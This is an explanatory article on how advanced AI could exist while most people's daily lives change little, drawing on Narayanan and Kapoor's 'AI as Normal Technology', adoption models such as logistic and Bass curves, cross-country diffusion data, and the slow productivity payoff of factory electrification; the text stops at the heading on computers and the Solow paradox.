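# Uneven diffusion of transformative technology: how an advanced AI could exist while most people's daily lives change little

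## What it means for an advanced AI to exist while daily life stays the same

Uneven diffusion occurs when a new technology reaches some uses, jobs and countries long before others, so a powerful machine can exist for years while most people live much as they did before it. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to pass from the first working versions into ordinary life. Economists, computer scientists and bloggers disagree over whether artificial intelligence will follow the same course. The hardest question is whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across most cognitive work, could exist while the average household notices little.

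People who think an advanced AI could exist while daily life changes little hold that the gap between what AI systems can do and how ordinary people live may last for years or even decades. The gap can be a delay before AI affects daily life, or an effect that is small compared with what AI can do. Daily life here means how people spend their time, what an hour's pay will buy, the work they do, and their housing, transport, care and schooling. This is a demanding standard for change. A man who asks a chatbot for a recipe has used AI, but his kitchen, commute and wage are the same as before.

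### From a new method to a changed habit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They divide the path from research to social effect into four stages. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate all four with a single example and show how researchers usually measure progress at each.

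| Stage | What happens | Example | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method | A large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text | Benchmarks (standard tests) |
| Innovation | Developers turn the method into a usable product | A code editor with an AI assistant | Uplift studies, which compare people with and without the tool |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the product | Individuals who make simple apps for themselves | Surveys |
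| Diffusion | Use spreads, and work, law and habit change with it | Software that fits each user closely | Economic indicators |

Suppose a mother who cannot program wants an app to share out the household chores. A language model that writes working code is no use to her until a company builds it into a product she can use. Then she has to hear of the product, try it, and learn to describe what she wants. Even with the app on her phone, her week is much the same. Larger changes would come only if millions of people made their own software and schools, shops and employers relied on them to do so.

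Capability belongs to the first stage. It is what an AI system can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A high score may be weak evidence about the later stages. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but, as Narayanan points out, lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

"Diffusion" also has a narrower meaning in marketing. Di Benedetto, in *Diffusion of Innovation*, treats adoption as something individuals do and diffusion as the sum of those decisions over a whole market. Narayanan and Kapoor also count changes in organisations, laws and norms as part of diffusion. A chatbot on nearly every phone would have diffused in the marketing sense even if offices and clinics still ran as before.

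Counts of users can mislead for a similar reason. Breadth of use is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, and depth is how much of their activity involves it (economists call these the extensive and intensive margins). Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, repeats its figures for August 2024, when 40% of US adults used generative AI. Most used it seldom, so it figured in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that estimate imply a gain of about a quarter in each hour of use, so the total was small because people used it for so few hours. The figures are two years old, but the distinction between breadth and depth applies to any later survey.

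*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors reported using AI, but that figure included doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Narayanan and Kapoor grant that AI reaches people faster than older inventions did. In the 1990s, households waited for computer prices to fall before they bought dial-up internet, and in the meantime people got some practice at work or at a friend's house. A new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of chatbot users almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deployment and argue that it is different from diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, fewer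 than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply only when OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose the model for the user in August 2025.

### What counts as advanced

Under some definitions, an AI counts as AGI only if it has changed daily life. In their newsletter essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether they rest on a system's effect on the world, its inner workings or its behaviour in controlled tests. OpenAI's 2018 definition required systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If a system must do most of the economy's work to count as AGI, then AGI cannot exist while work stays the same. Likewise, "transformative AI" means AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor object that definitions based on effects describe the state of the world, which no laboratory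 can test by examining a machine.

The claim that an advanced AI could exist while daily life changes little makes sense only if "advanced" is defined by capability. But a system can pass many tests and still fail at ordinary jobs. Daily life may therefore stay the same partly because systems that score well are not yet dependable at work, and partly because firms and laws have yet to change.

### The view from 2026

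By autumn 2026 the strongest AI systems could fairly be called advanced. Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, reported in July that an AI model had disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old open problem in mathematics. He added that Terence Tao, whom he calls the greatest living mathematician, had used AI to help him understand the solution. Around the same time AI settled an important open question in quantum cryptography, and OpenAI has since announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem. In May, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, complained that the company had released neither the code nor the logs, but accepted that evidence was mounting that agents can do certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help.

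Smith concludes that AGI, or whatever one calls it, is "certainly here", but that "the world remains much the same". People still drive to work or take the train, sit at a computer, scroll on their phones and collect their pay. Productivity growth has been decent but not remarkable, and the United States employs slightly more long-distance truck drivers than it did ten years ago. Smith believes that most people now use AI every day, which makes the lack of change more surprising.

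Smith quotes two writers who share the impression but explain it differently. Ruxandra Teslo describes a man at a conference who said that a few years ago today's capabilities would have astonished him, and he would have expected them to come with a far more changed world. She blames bottlenecks in governance and other frictions. Clifford Sosin thinks superintelligence has arrived and has turned out to be "kind of incremental", because a better reasoner still has to get its facts from the world. He invites doubters to talk for an hour to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and then to their ten smartest friends.

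AI researcher Nathan Lambert draws a similar view from his own experience in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026). During a few weeks away from work for his wedding, he used AI only to search and to draw up a seating chart. He calls AI a "rounding error in everyday life" and finds few direct effects on family, food, transport or entertainment. He points out that the industrial revolutions brought households cheap clothing, cooking ware, indoor plumbing and better light, whereas AI has so far given most people no comparable physical good.

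Both observers are well placed, but their impressions are limited evidence. Lambert draws on a single holiday. Smith's employment and productivity figures are firmer, though national totals can stay flat while particular groups gain or lose substantially. Still, neither man is a sceptic about the technology, and both would have had reason to notice a transformation.

### Delay, partial reach and lasting limit

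"AI will leave daily life much the same" can mean at least three things, and people who agree with the statement often have different meanings in mind.

It can mean that daily life does change, but decades after the AI capability arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor hold this view of AI's economic effects. The frictions Teslo describes also fit it, since people can in principle remove them. Lambert thinks we are in the first five years of a diffusion process that will take fifty.

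It can also mean that some occupations or countries change a great deal while most change little. Lambert thinks AI is becoming as basic as electricity for knowledge work, which he puts at roughly half of the US economy. He worries about a tool that brings only half of society along. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect useful products to arrive at very different times in different sectors. They argue that China's models were at most a year behind American ones when they wrote, but that the country lagged well behind in the cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training that let firms use AI.

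In the strongest sense, there is a lasting limit, and more capability never changes daily life much. Sosin's argument points this way, as does the conjecture that intelligence has diminishing returns. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) relays an illustrative calculation by the economist Charles Jones that also points this way. In it, AI that replaced all cognitive labour would raise total output by 19%, which would be welcome but far from a new way of life. Smith takes the idea of diminishing returns seriously but still expects that AI could bring huge productivity gains, partly because data-centre builders can add machine minds at will, which nobody can do with people.

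The same writer can use more than one of these meanings. Lambert expects AI's effects to be clear after a century, which is a delay. He also thinks it very likely that in fifty years the average American's home, appliances, relationships and vehicles will look much as they do now. That could be a very long delay or a limit on what AI does for a household, and nothing in 2026 would settle which. All three versions predict striking laboratory results and little change in daily life today, but their later predictions differ. If the effects are only delayed, they should spread from early users to everyone else. If AI's reach is partial, the spread should stop at some group or border. If there is a lasting limit, even people who use AI deeply for years should still live much like their neighbours.

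### Why this is not a claim that AI is stalling

None of the three versions requires AI progress to slow down. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many of its users, which they found strange because they expect slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. For the same reason, they say, a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against them. AI's mathematical advances in 2026 therefore don't refute slow diffusion, though they do refute anyone who predicted little change in daily life because AI would stop improving.

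Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption also slows invention, because in many fields developers can improve a product only by watching it in use. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast AI can progress. Second Thoughts contrasts AlphaZero, which needed about three hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human in history, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took some two decades to develop because developers had to prove each improvement on the road.

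Mathematics is closer to chess in this respect, because checking a proof doesn't require roads or customers. This may be why AI affected mathematicians before truck drivers, which Smith says few people expected. It also suggests that the gap between what AI can do and how much daily life changes will be widest in activities that laboratories can train AI to do on their own and that take up little of most people's day.

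### The thesis of "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", which they mean as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They predict that transformative economic and social effects will take decades. Companies must first build products that work, then workers must learn to use them, firms must reorganise, and governments must settle the rules, some of which will slow adoption for the sake of safety. These steps move at different speeds, and a better model speeds up only some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the history of general-purpose technologies such as steam, electricity and computing, which most of the economy uses, which keep improving and which prompt further inventions. Even in the Industrial Revolution, they note in *AGI is not a milestone*, annual growth averaged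 below 3%, and it was extraordinary because it lasted for decades.

The word "normal" has caused much confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their later guide that it does not mean mundane or predictable. Cars and social media were normal technologies in their sense, and both had large effects that few people foresaw. AI companions and the delusions that some users develop in long conversations with chatbots have already surprised most observers. They admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects to the word. It cites an interview in which Narayanan foresees AI systems to which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions, and doubts that such a system would fall short of AGI. This is a fair objection to the word, but it also shows how much capability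 Narayanan and Kapoor can accept without giving up their timescale.

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is that AI affects society when people deploy it, through a long chain of causes. They call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology. But a long chain of causes does not have to take decades. Someone could accept every step and still expect the whole process to take five years, because AI may adapt itself to existing jobs, or because quick adopters may drive slow ones out of business. Second Thoughts raises both possibilities. The dispute is over how long each step takes, where Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on history. They concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves.

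Early evidence fits Kapoor and Narayanan's account. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay they discuss in May 2026, accepts their view of the labour market because US output growth is average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and pay are rising even in jobs that looked vulnerable to automation. This does not prove much, since an economy in the first years of a fast transformation might look the same. Thompson disagrees with them about the dangers of AI, and they treat misuse as an exception to their own account because an attacker does not have to retrain a workforce or reorganise a firm to use a new capability. Some harms could therefore reach ordinary people well before most of the benefits do.

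## How new technologies spread and how long past ones took

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change daily life largely because earlier technologies did. Economists have measured the spread of dozens of those technologies, from farm seed to the internet. The share of users usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its final level.

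### Hybrid corn

The classic case is hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines and which yields more than ordinary corn. In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) modelled its spread through American states and farming districts with logistic curves, the simplest mathematical version of the S-curve. Three numbers define each curve: the date when the rise began, its speed, and the ceiling where it levelled off. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Hybrid corn*, the curves accounted for at least 98% of the variation in the data.

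Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, attributed district differences in the adoption of hybrid corn mainly to profit. Farmers in parts of Iowa planted 10% of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948. The South lagged partly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality and seed companies went first to the districts with the largest markets. Good southern hybrids appeared only in the mid-1940s.

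Once hybrid corn seed was on sale, farmers on good land switched to it faster because they gained more from it. Hybrids outyielded ordinary corn by about 15 to 20% nearly everywhere, which meant more extra bushels on good land than on poor land. The share of land eventually planted with hybrids differed for the same reason. By 1959 hybrids covered close to 100% of the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but they had levelled off at roughly 30 to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas. Farmers there had known about hybrids for years, but the seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

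### Why use follows an S

The oldest explanation treats a new technology like an infection. People take it up after they meet someone who already has it, so growth is slow while users are few, and slow again when few non-users remain. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, t is time in years and k is the speed of contagion, then

dF/dt = kF(1 − F).

The solution is the logistic curve, which is easiest to use in the form ln(F/(1 − F)) = k(t − t₅₀), where t₅₀ is the year in which half have adopted. The left-hand side is −2.20 when F is 10% and +2.20 when F is 90%, so the rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/k years. If it takes 30 years, k is about 0.146. At 1% the left-hand side is −4.60, so the earlier climb from 1% to 10% takes 2.40/0.146, or about 16 years. The climb from 0.1% to 1% takes about another 16 years. Even in its fastest year, at the halfway point, such a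 technology gains less than 4 percentage points. Hybrid corn could spread much faster. In a district with a k of 1, the seed went from 12% to 88% of the acreage in four years.

The contagion equation has an odd feature, which is that a technology with no users can never get its first one. The Bass model, which marketing researchers use to forecast sales of new products, removes this difficulty:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

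F again stands for the share who have adopted, and 1 − F for the share who have not yet adopted. The coefficient p is the yearly rate at which the remaining people adopt without the influence of earlier adopters, perhaps because of an advertisement or a news report. The coefficient q is the strength of imitation, which matters more as F grows. If p is zero, the equation becomes the contagion model with q in place of k. If q is zero, the adoption curve is not S-shaped, because adoption is fastest at the launch and slows from then on.

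Suppose the imitation coefficient q is 0.146 and 0.2% of non-users adopt unprompted each year, so that p is 0.002. The product reaches 10% of its market 15 years after launch. If heavy publicity raises p to 0.01, it reaches 10% after about six and a half years, but the time from 10% to 90% falls only from 29 years to 25. A fast start is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the rest of the market will adopt.

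A threshold model, which economists also call a probit or rank model, does not assume that people imitate each other. Each person adopts when the benefit exceeds the cost, and people differ in how much they benefit. If a washing machine is worth $500 to the average household, and values follow a bell curve with about two-thirds of households between $350 and $650, then about 2% of households buy one at a price of $800. The share rises to 16% at $650, 50% at $500, 84% at $350 and 98% at $200. If the price falls by $150 every five years, ownership follows an S-shaped curve over time.

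The effect of a price cut differs between these models. In the threshold model, a cut from $650 to $500 brings in a third of all households at once. If the price then stays at $500, adoption stays at half of households. A better machine has the same effect as a cheaper one because it raises the benefit. The contagion equation contains no price, so a cut matters only if it raises k or the number of potential adopters. Use would then grow faster from its present level but would not jump. The same is true of the Bass model, except that a lower price may also raise p, and the extra early buyers then attract imitators.

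Real technologies seem to spread for a mixture of these reasons. Griliches's finding about profit fits a threshold, but he also wrote that farmers doubted the new seed was any good and took time to change their minds. Economics Observatory's *How do new technologies spread across the global economy?* lists lack of knowledge and differing attitudes to risk together as one of two main drivers of diffusion. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, adds that a firm's gain from a new method may shrink as competitors adopt it too.

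A close fit to the curve doesn't show which explanation is right. Griliches later noted that time was "essentially exogenous" in his logistic curve, so use in the curve rises as the years pass, whatever happens to the seed or its price. Anyone who extends such a curve into the future assumes that prices and quality will keep changing much as they have so far.

### Two centuries of adoption across countries

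In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that the average adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, was 45 years.

Comin and Hobijn inferred when each country began using a technology from how growth in its use changed over time, rather than looking up the first telephone or steamship. Growth slows as a technology ages, so a country where use is still climbing steeply probably began late. In their 2008 draft, they estimated an average lag of 47 years and dated the start of steam and motor ship use to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The American lag was 25 years, counted from the first US steamboat patent in 1788.

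The method worked for 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data. For most of the others, it gave starting dates more than ten years before the technology was invented, and Comin and Hobijn excluded them. The average lag is therefore estimated from about two-thirds of the cases.

In the 2008 draft, the average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that the technology was invented. This acceleration began long before computers. Japan after 1867 and the East Asian "tigers" after the Second World War grew rich while their lags shrank towards those of the leading economies.

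How much a country uses a technology depends on more than how early it arrived. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. They also estimated how much each country used a technology once it had arrived, adjusting for income and arrival date. The table gives their averages for eight of the technologies.

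| Technology | Invention date | Average adoption lag (years) | Depth of use in the average country, as a share of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
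| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

Adoption lags fell everywhere, and faster outside the West, so the gap in arrival dates narrowed, but the gap in depth of use widened. With each later year of invention, a technology's depth of use outside the West fell by about 0.5% relative to Western countries, or roughly 40% over a century. Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a model of economic growth. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the non-Western average in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the ratio grew by a factor of 3.9. In the model, differences in diffusion alone made it grow by a factor of 2.9. Late arrival explained much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and shallow use explained much of it in the twentieth.

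If this pattern holds, a country can have a technology for decades while most of its people get little from it. Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies and again found an average lag of about four decades (41 years), with depth in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones. Mobile networks were the exception, which is some evidence that the pattern has begun to change. For 4G, depth in developing economies was 135% of the advanced level, which they interpret as leapfrogging, where countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile.

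However, the data for 2G, 3G and 4G measure how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The data for mobile phones and the internet measure users, and by the same estimates, depth of use in developing economies is only about 43% of the level in advanced economies. Signals have reached poor countries quickly, but the evidence that depth of use has started to even out is much weaker.

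### Jobs and homes in the United States

Technologies also take a long time to spread within a rich country. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) searched patents, job advertisements and companies' calls with investors for phrases that describe new technologies. It found that 56% of the technologies with the greatest economic impact came from two American locations. An earlier version of the paper, by Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, identified these as Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor, and estimated that hiring for jobs involving a new technology takes around 50 years to spread across the country. Online job advertisements do not go back that far, so the estimate is presumably extrapolated from a shorter period.

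New technologies reach less skilled workers sooner than they reach distant towns. A 2021 summary by the think tank ITIF reports that average pay in jobs that use a new technology falls by 15% within the technology's first decade. The average can fall without anyone taking a pay cut, because the first such jobs go to highly paid specialists and lower-paid occupations join them later.

The available timings for household technologies start and end at different events, so the table lists both events for each one. The timings for electricity, computers and the internet come from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI company Anthropic. The telephone figure comes from Comin and Mestieri, and the 3G figure comes from Fink and colleagues.

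| Technology | The count starts | The count ends | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | US cities have power | US farm households have it | Over 30 |
| Telephone | Invention, 1876 | Estimated adoption in the average country | 49 |
| Personal computer | First mass-market model, 1981 | Most US homes have one | About 20 |
| Internet | Early public use in the US | Use reaches the rate that AI reached in two years | About 5 |
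| 3G, an early network for smartphones | Public launch in Japan, 2001 | Estimated adoption in the average country | 7 |

Of these, the computer has the clearest household measure, and it shows that a country can adopt a technology, in the economists' sense, well before the typical family there owns it. Comin and Mestieri date the personal computer from 1973 and give it an average adoption lag of 14 years, so the average country had adopted it by about 1987. Most homes in the United States, one of the world's earliest adopters, did not have one until about 2001.

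Household technologies also depend on one another. A farm family could not use an electric washing machine until the power lines arrived, so the thirty-year delay in rural electricity held back every appliance that plugs into a wall. The internet could spread quickly partly because many homes already had a computer and nearly all had a telephone line. A technology like this may have a short adoption lag only because people spent the previous decades buying the things it requires.

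### Where the count begins

All of these durations depend on a starting date, and historians could defend several for most technologies. Michael Faraday showed in 1831 that a moving magnet produces an electric current. Thomas Edison demonstrated a practical light bulb in 1879, and his power station on Pearl Street in New York began to sell electricity in 1882. Comin and Hobijn use 1882 as the starting date. The average lag in Comin and Mestieri's data is 47 years from that date, but it would be 98 years from Faraday's discovery. In the same data, the internet's lag is six years from 1983, when its present communication rules came into use. It would be 20 years from the start of ARPANET, the American research network of 1969.

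The choice of starting date can also distort comparisons within a single study. Fink and colleagues date 3G and 4G from their commercial launch, but solar power from a cell that Bell Labs made in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973. They report average lags of two years for 4G, 37 for electric cars and 56 for solar power. Part of this gap arises because the count for 4G leaves out the years in the laboratory, although solar panels and electric cars surely do spread more slowly than mobile signals.

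The same dispute arises with AI. Its spread looks extraordinarily fast if counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, but slower than electricity's if counted from the first artificial neural networks in the 1950s. Neither date is wrong, but a forecaster who compares AI since 2022 with electricity since Faraday has determined the result by choosing those dates. The most useful starting point for measuring the gap between capability and daily life is the year a system could first do the task in question, which varies by task.

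### The technologies that are missing

Comin and Mestieri treat their 25 technologies as a representative sample of everything people invented over two centuries, but they picked major technologies with good records in both rich and poor countries, which failed technologies don't leave. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, carried passengers for 27 years but changed hardly anyone's daily life. A sample that leaves out such cases can show how long successful technologies took, but not how likely a new one is to succeed. It also makes the average wait look shorter than it was, because a technology that never arrives has no lag to include in the average.

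The same selection exaggerates how much diffusion has sped up. A technology from 1983 could enter the sample only if it spread within a couple of decades, so one that needs sixty years is still missing. For example, Comin and Mestieri's list includes kidney transplants, which date from 1954 and have a lag of 14 years, but not solar power, which dates from the same year. When Fink and colleagues added solar power, its lag was longer than electricity's. Still, missing technologies can't account for the whole acceleration, because Comin and Hobijn found nearly the same trend before 1950 as after it, and slow technologies from the earlier period have had time to appear.

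Treating first use as full use also distorts estimates of how far a technology has spread. When Iowa farmers first tried hybrid seed, almost none planted all their corn with it, and most gave it only a small part of their land. The share of farmers who used hybrids was therefore well above the share of corn that was hybrid. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer follow a logistic curve once the data include depth of use. The number of households with a telephone must eventually level off, for example, but the number of calls they make can keep rising for decades. The number of users can therefore follow an S-curve while the amount they use the technology follows almost any path.

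### Forecasts for a technology outside the sample

Adoption lags of several decades have been common, even for inventions that later seemed indispensable, so slow early growth does not mean that a technology has failed. But the average lag is a weak basis for prediction because lags vary so widely. A tenth of those in Comin and Mestieri's data are eight years or less, and a tenth are 82 or more. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for only 18%. The technology itself therefore matters most, but nobody has yet observed its effect when the technology is new.

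Accounting for the historical acceleration in adoption helps only a little. In Comin and Mestieri's data, the typical lag between a technology's invention and its first use in a country falls by about 1% for each later year of invention. Extending this trend to a technology invented in 2022 gives a lag of about eight years, but the same trend gives 12 years for the internet, twice the estimate in their data. Even an accurate figure would show only when a typical country starts using the technology, which is far short of a change in how its people live.

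Early data on a new technology can't show where its use will level off. Suppose two technologies both start with 1% of the population and spread at the 30-year pace worked out above, but one will eventually reach everyone and the other will stop at 30%. After ten years their shares are 4.2% and 3.9%, a difference too small for any survey to detect reliably. After forty years they are 78% and 28%. Generative AI's small share of American work hours in 2024 is just as hard to interpret, because it would look much the same whether the technology will eventually transform most work or only ever suit a minority of jobs.

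The ceiling on adoption can also move. Griliches expected the share of land under hybrid corn to rise in marginal areas as breeders produced better seed, and AI systems have improved far faster than corn did. Better systems may make AI worth its cost in more jobs. How many more depends on what employers and households must change before they can use it, and a curve fitted to the number of users doesn't account for those changes.

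## Why productivity rises only after work is reorganized

American factories began to use electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Manufacturers gained little from electricity while they used it to turn the old machinery, and much more once they rebuilt their factories around it. Economists use the term complementary investment for spending on such changes, including training, redesign, software and new procedures. Without it, a new technology yields little. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economist Paul David (1990) compared computers with electricity to explain why computers had done little for productivity by then. Writers on AI now make the same comparison with electricity.

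### From one steam engine to a motor for every machine

Until the late nineteenth century, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines in most factories. It turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that a large plant could have thousands of feet of shafting and thousands of drip oilers for workers to fill. If the engine broke down, work stopped throughout the building.

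Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Edison's power station opened. At first, most factories that bought a large motor put it where the steam engine had been. In 1895 a visitor to the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found one motor in the basement driving 1,200 looms through belts and shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the weavers worked much as before.

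In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors that turned about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 workshops. A manager could shut down one workshop and leave the rest running. Owners also had more choice in the shape of their buildings. The Keating Wheel Company's Connecticut factory of 1897 had workshops in six wings at right angles to the main block, a layout that would have been very awkward to drive with belts.

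This arrangement, known as group drive, typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so even the largest of these savings lowered total costs by less than 1%. A factory owner who thought of electricity as cheap power had little reason to adopt it quickly.

The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. This usually cost more to install than group drive because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. Together, the motors needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor serving the whole group. But managers could now arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. With the shafts gone, cranes could carry heavy parts to any point on the floor, light reached the benches, and belts no longer stirred up greasy dust. Roofs and walls no longer had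 to support shafting either, so companies could build lighter, single-storey plants with materials moving through them in a line (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*).

An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they used several times as much power as shafts and belts. These were enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so their results were probably better than average. Even so, a 20% rise in output was worth far more than a 25% cut in the coal bill.

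Devine gives figures for electricity's share of the power that drove factory machinery, and for manufacturing output per hour of work and per unit of capital (buildings, equipment and stocks of goods).

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
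| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 electricity supplied more than half of the power that drove factory machinery, yet output per hour had grown by only about 1.1% a year over the previous decade, slightly less than in the decade before that. In the 1920s it grew by about 5.6% a year. Output per unit of capital fell until 1919 and then rose steeply. This fits David and Wright's account, in which firms at first often added motors to existing equipment and later built plants that needed less equipment.

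Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain, followed the same pattern. In manufacturing, it was less than 1% a year for about three decades, then more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. It rose in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

### Why factories took forty years

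Owners had sound reasons to wait. A steam-driven plant that still worked was already paid for, and a new electric one had to be much better to justify scrapping it. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. Engineers also disagreed about the best layout, and one at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926.

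Electricity was also expensive at first. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, which small firms often could not afford to do. Utilities' prices fell substantially after 1914, and by 1919 purchased power ran 57% of motor capacity. Part of the forty-year delay was therefore due to the price of power, and would have happened even if every manager had known from the start how to lay out an electric factory.

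Some utilities provided advice along with electricity. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. Its sales department knew that a customer who only replaced an engine with a motor might see little benefit.

Not every new source of power required so much change. Devine notes that when American manufacturers moved from water to steam earlier in the nineteenth century, they kept much the same methods of distributing power and organising machines. They chose steam mainly for its cost and because it worked away from rivers and in every season. Electrification lagged because factories had to reorganise to use what electricity made possible, so the same lag does not necessarily apply to every technology.

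### How much of the surge came from electricity

David and Wright attribute the productivity surge of the 1920s to the combination of new electrified factories and expensive labour. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States. The First World War cut off this supply of labour, and new laws then kept it low. After 1920, hourly pay in industry was 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had good reason to choose their workers more carefully, keep them longer and get more from each hour.

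British factories had caught up with American ones in their use of electric power by the end of the 1930s. Yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War. David and Wright suggest that schooling was one reason growth was not faster. American employers could hire high-school graduates who readily learned one new routine after another, while British apprenticeships were in decline and nothing comparable had replaced them. If so, electrification also required investment in schooling that no factory owner could make alone.

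Later work disputes both the timing and the size of the effect. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, separated the long-run trend in output per hour from the booms and slumps around it. They estimate that annual American growth rose by about 1 percentage point, mostly between 1906 and 1924, and that a good part of the 1920s surge was cyclical. Productivity growth accelerated later in Britain and Japan, and not at all in Germany, where output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1925 to 1938, hardly faster than during two booms before the First World War.

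Few factories had a motor on every machine by 1906, so an acceleration that began that year is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gains had to wait until they did. But group drive had already allowed some reorganisation, and Ristuccia and Solomou still find that faster productivity growth was associated with the spread of electricity in three of their four countries. The effect they estimate is smaller but not trivial, since an extra percentage point a year for twenty years makes an hour's work 22% more productive. Their estimate is a safer guide to what a general-purpose technology can do than the 5% growth of a single exceptional decade.

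### Computers and the Solow paradox

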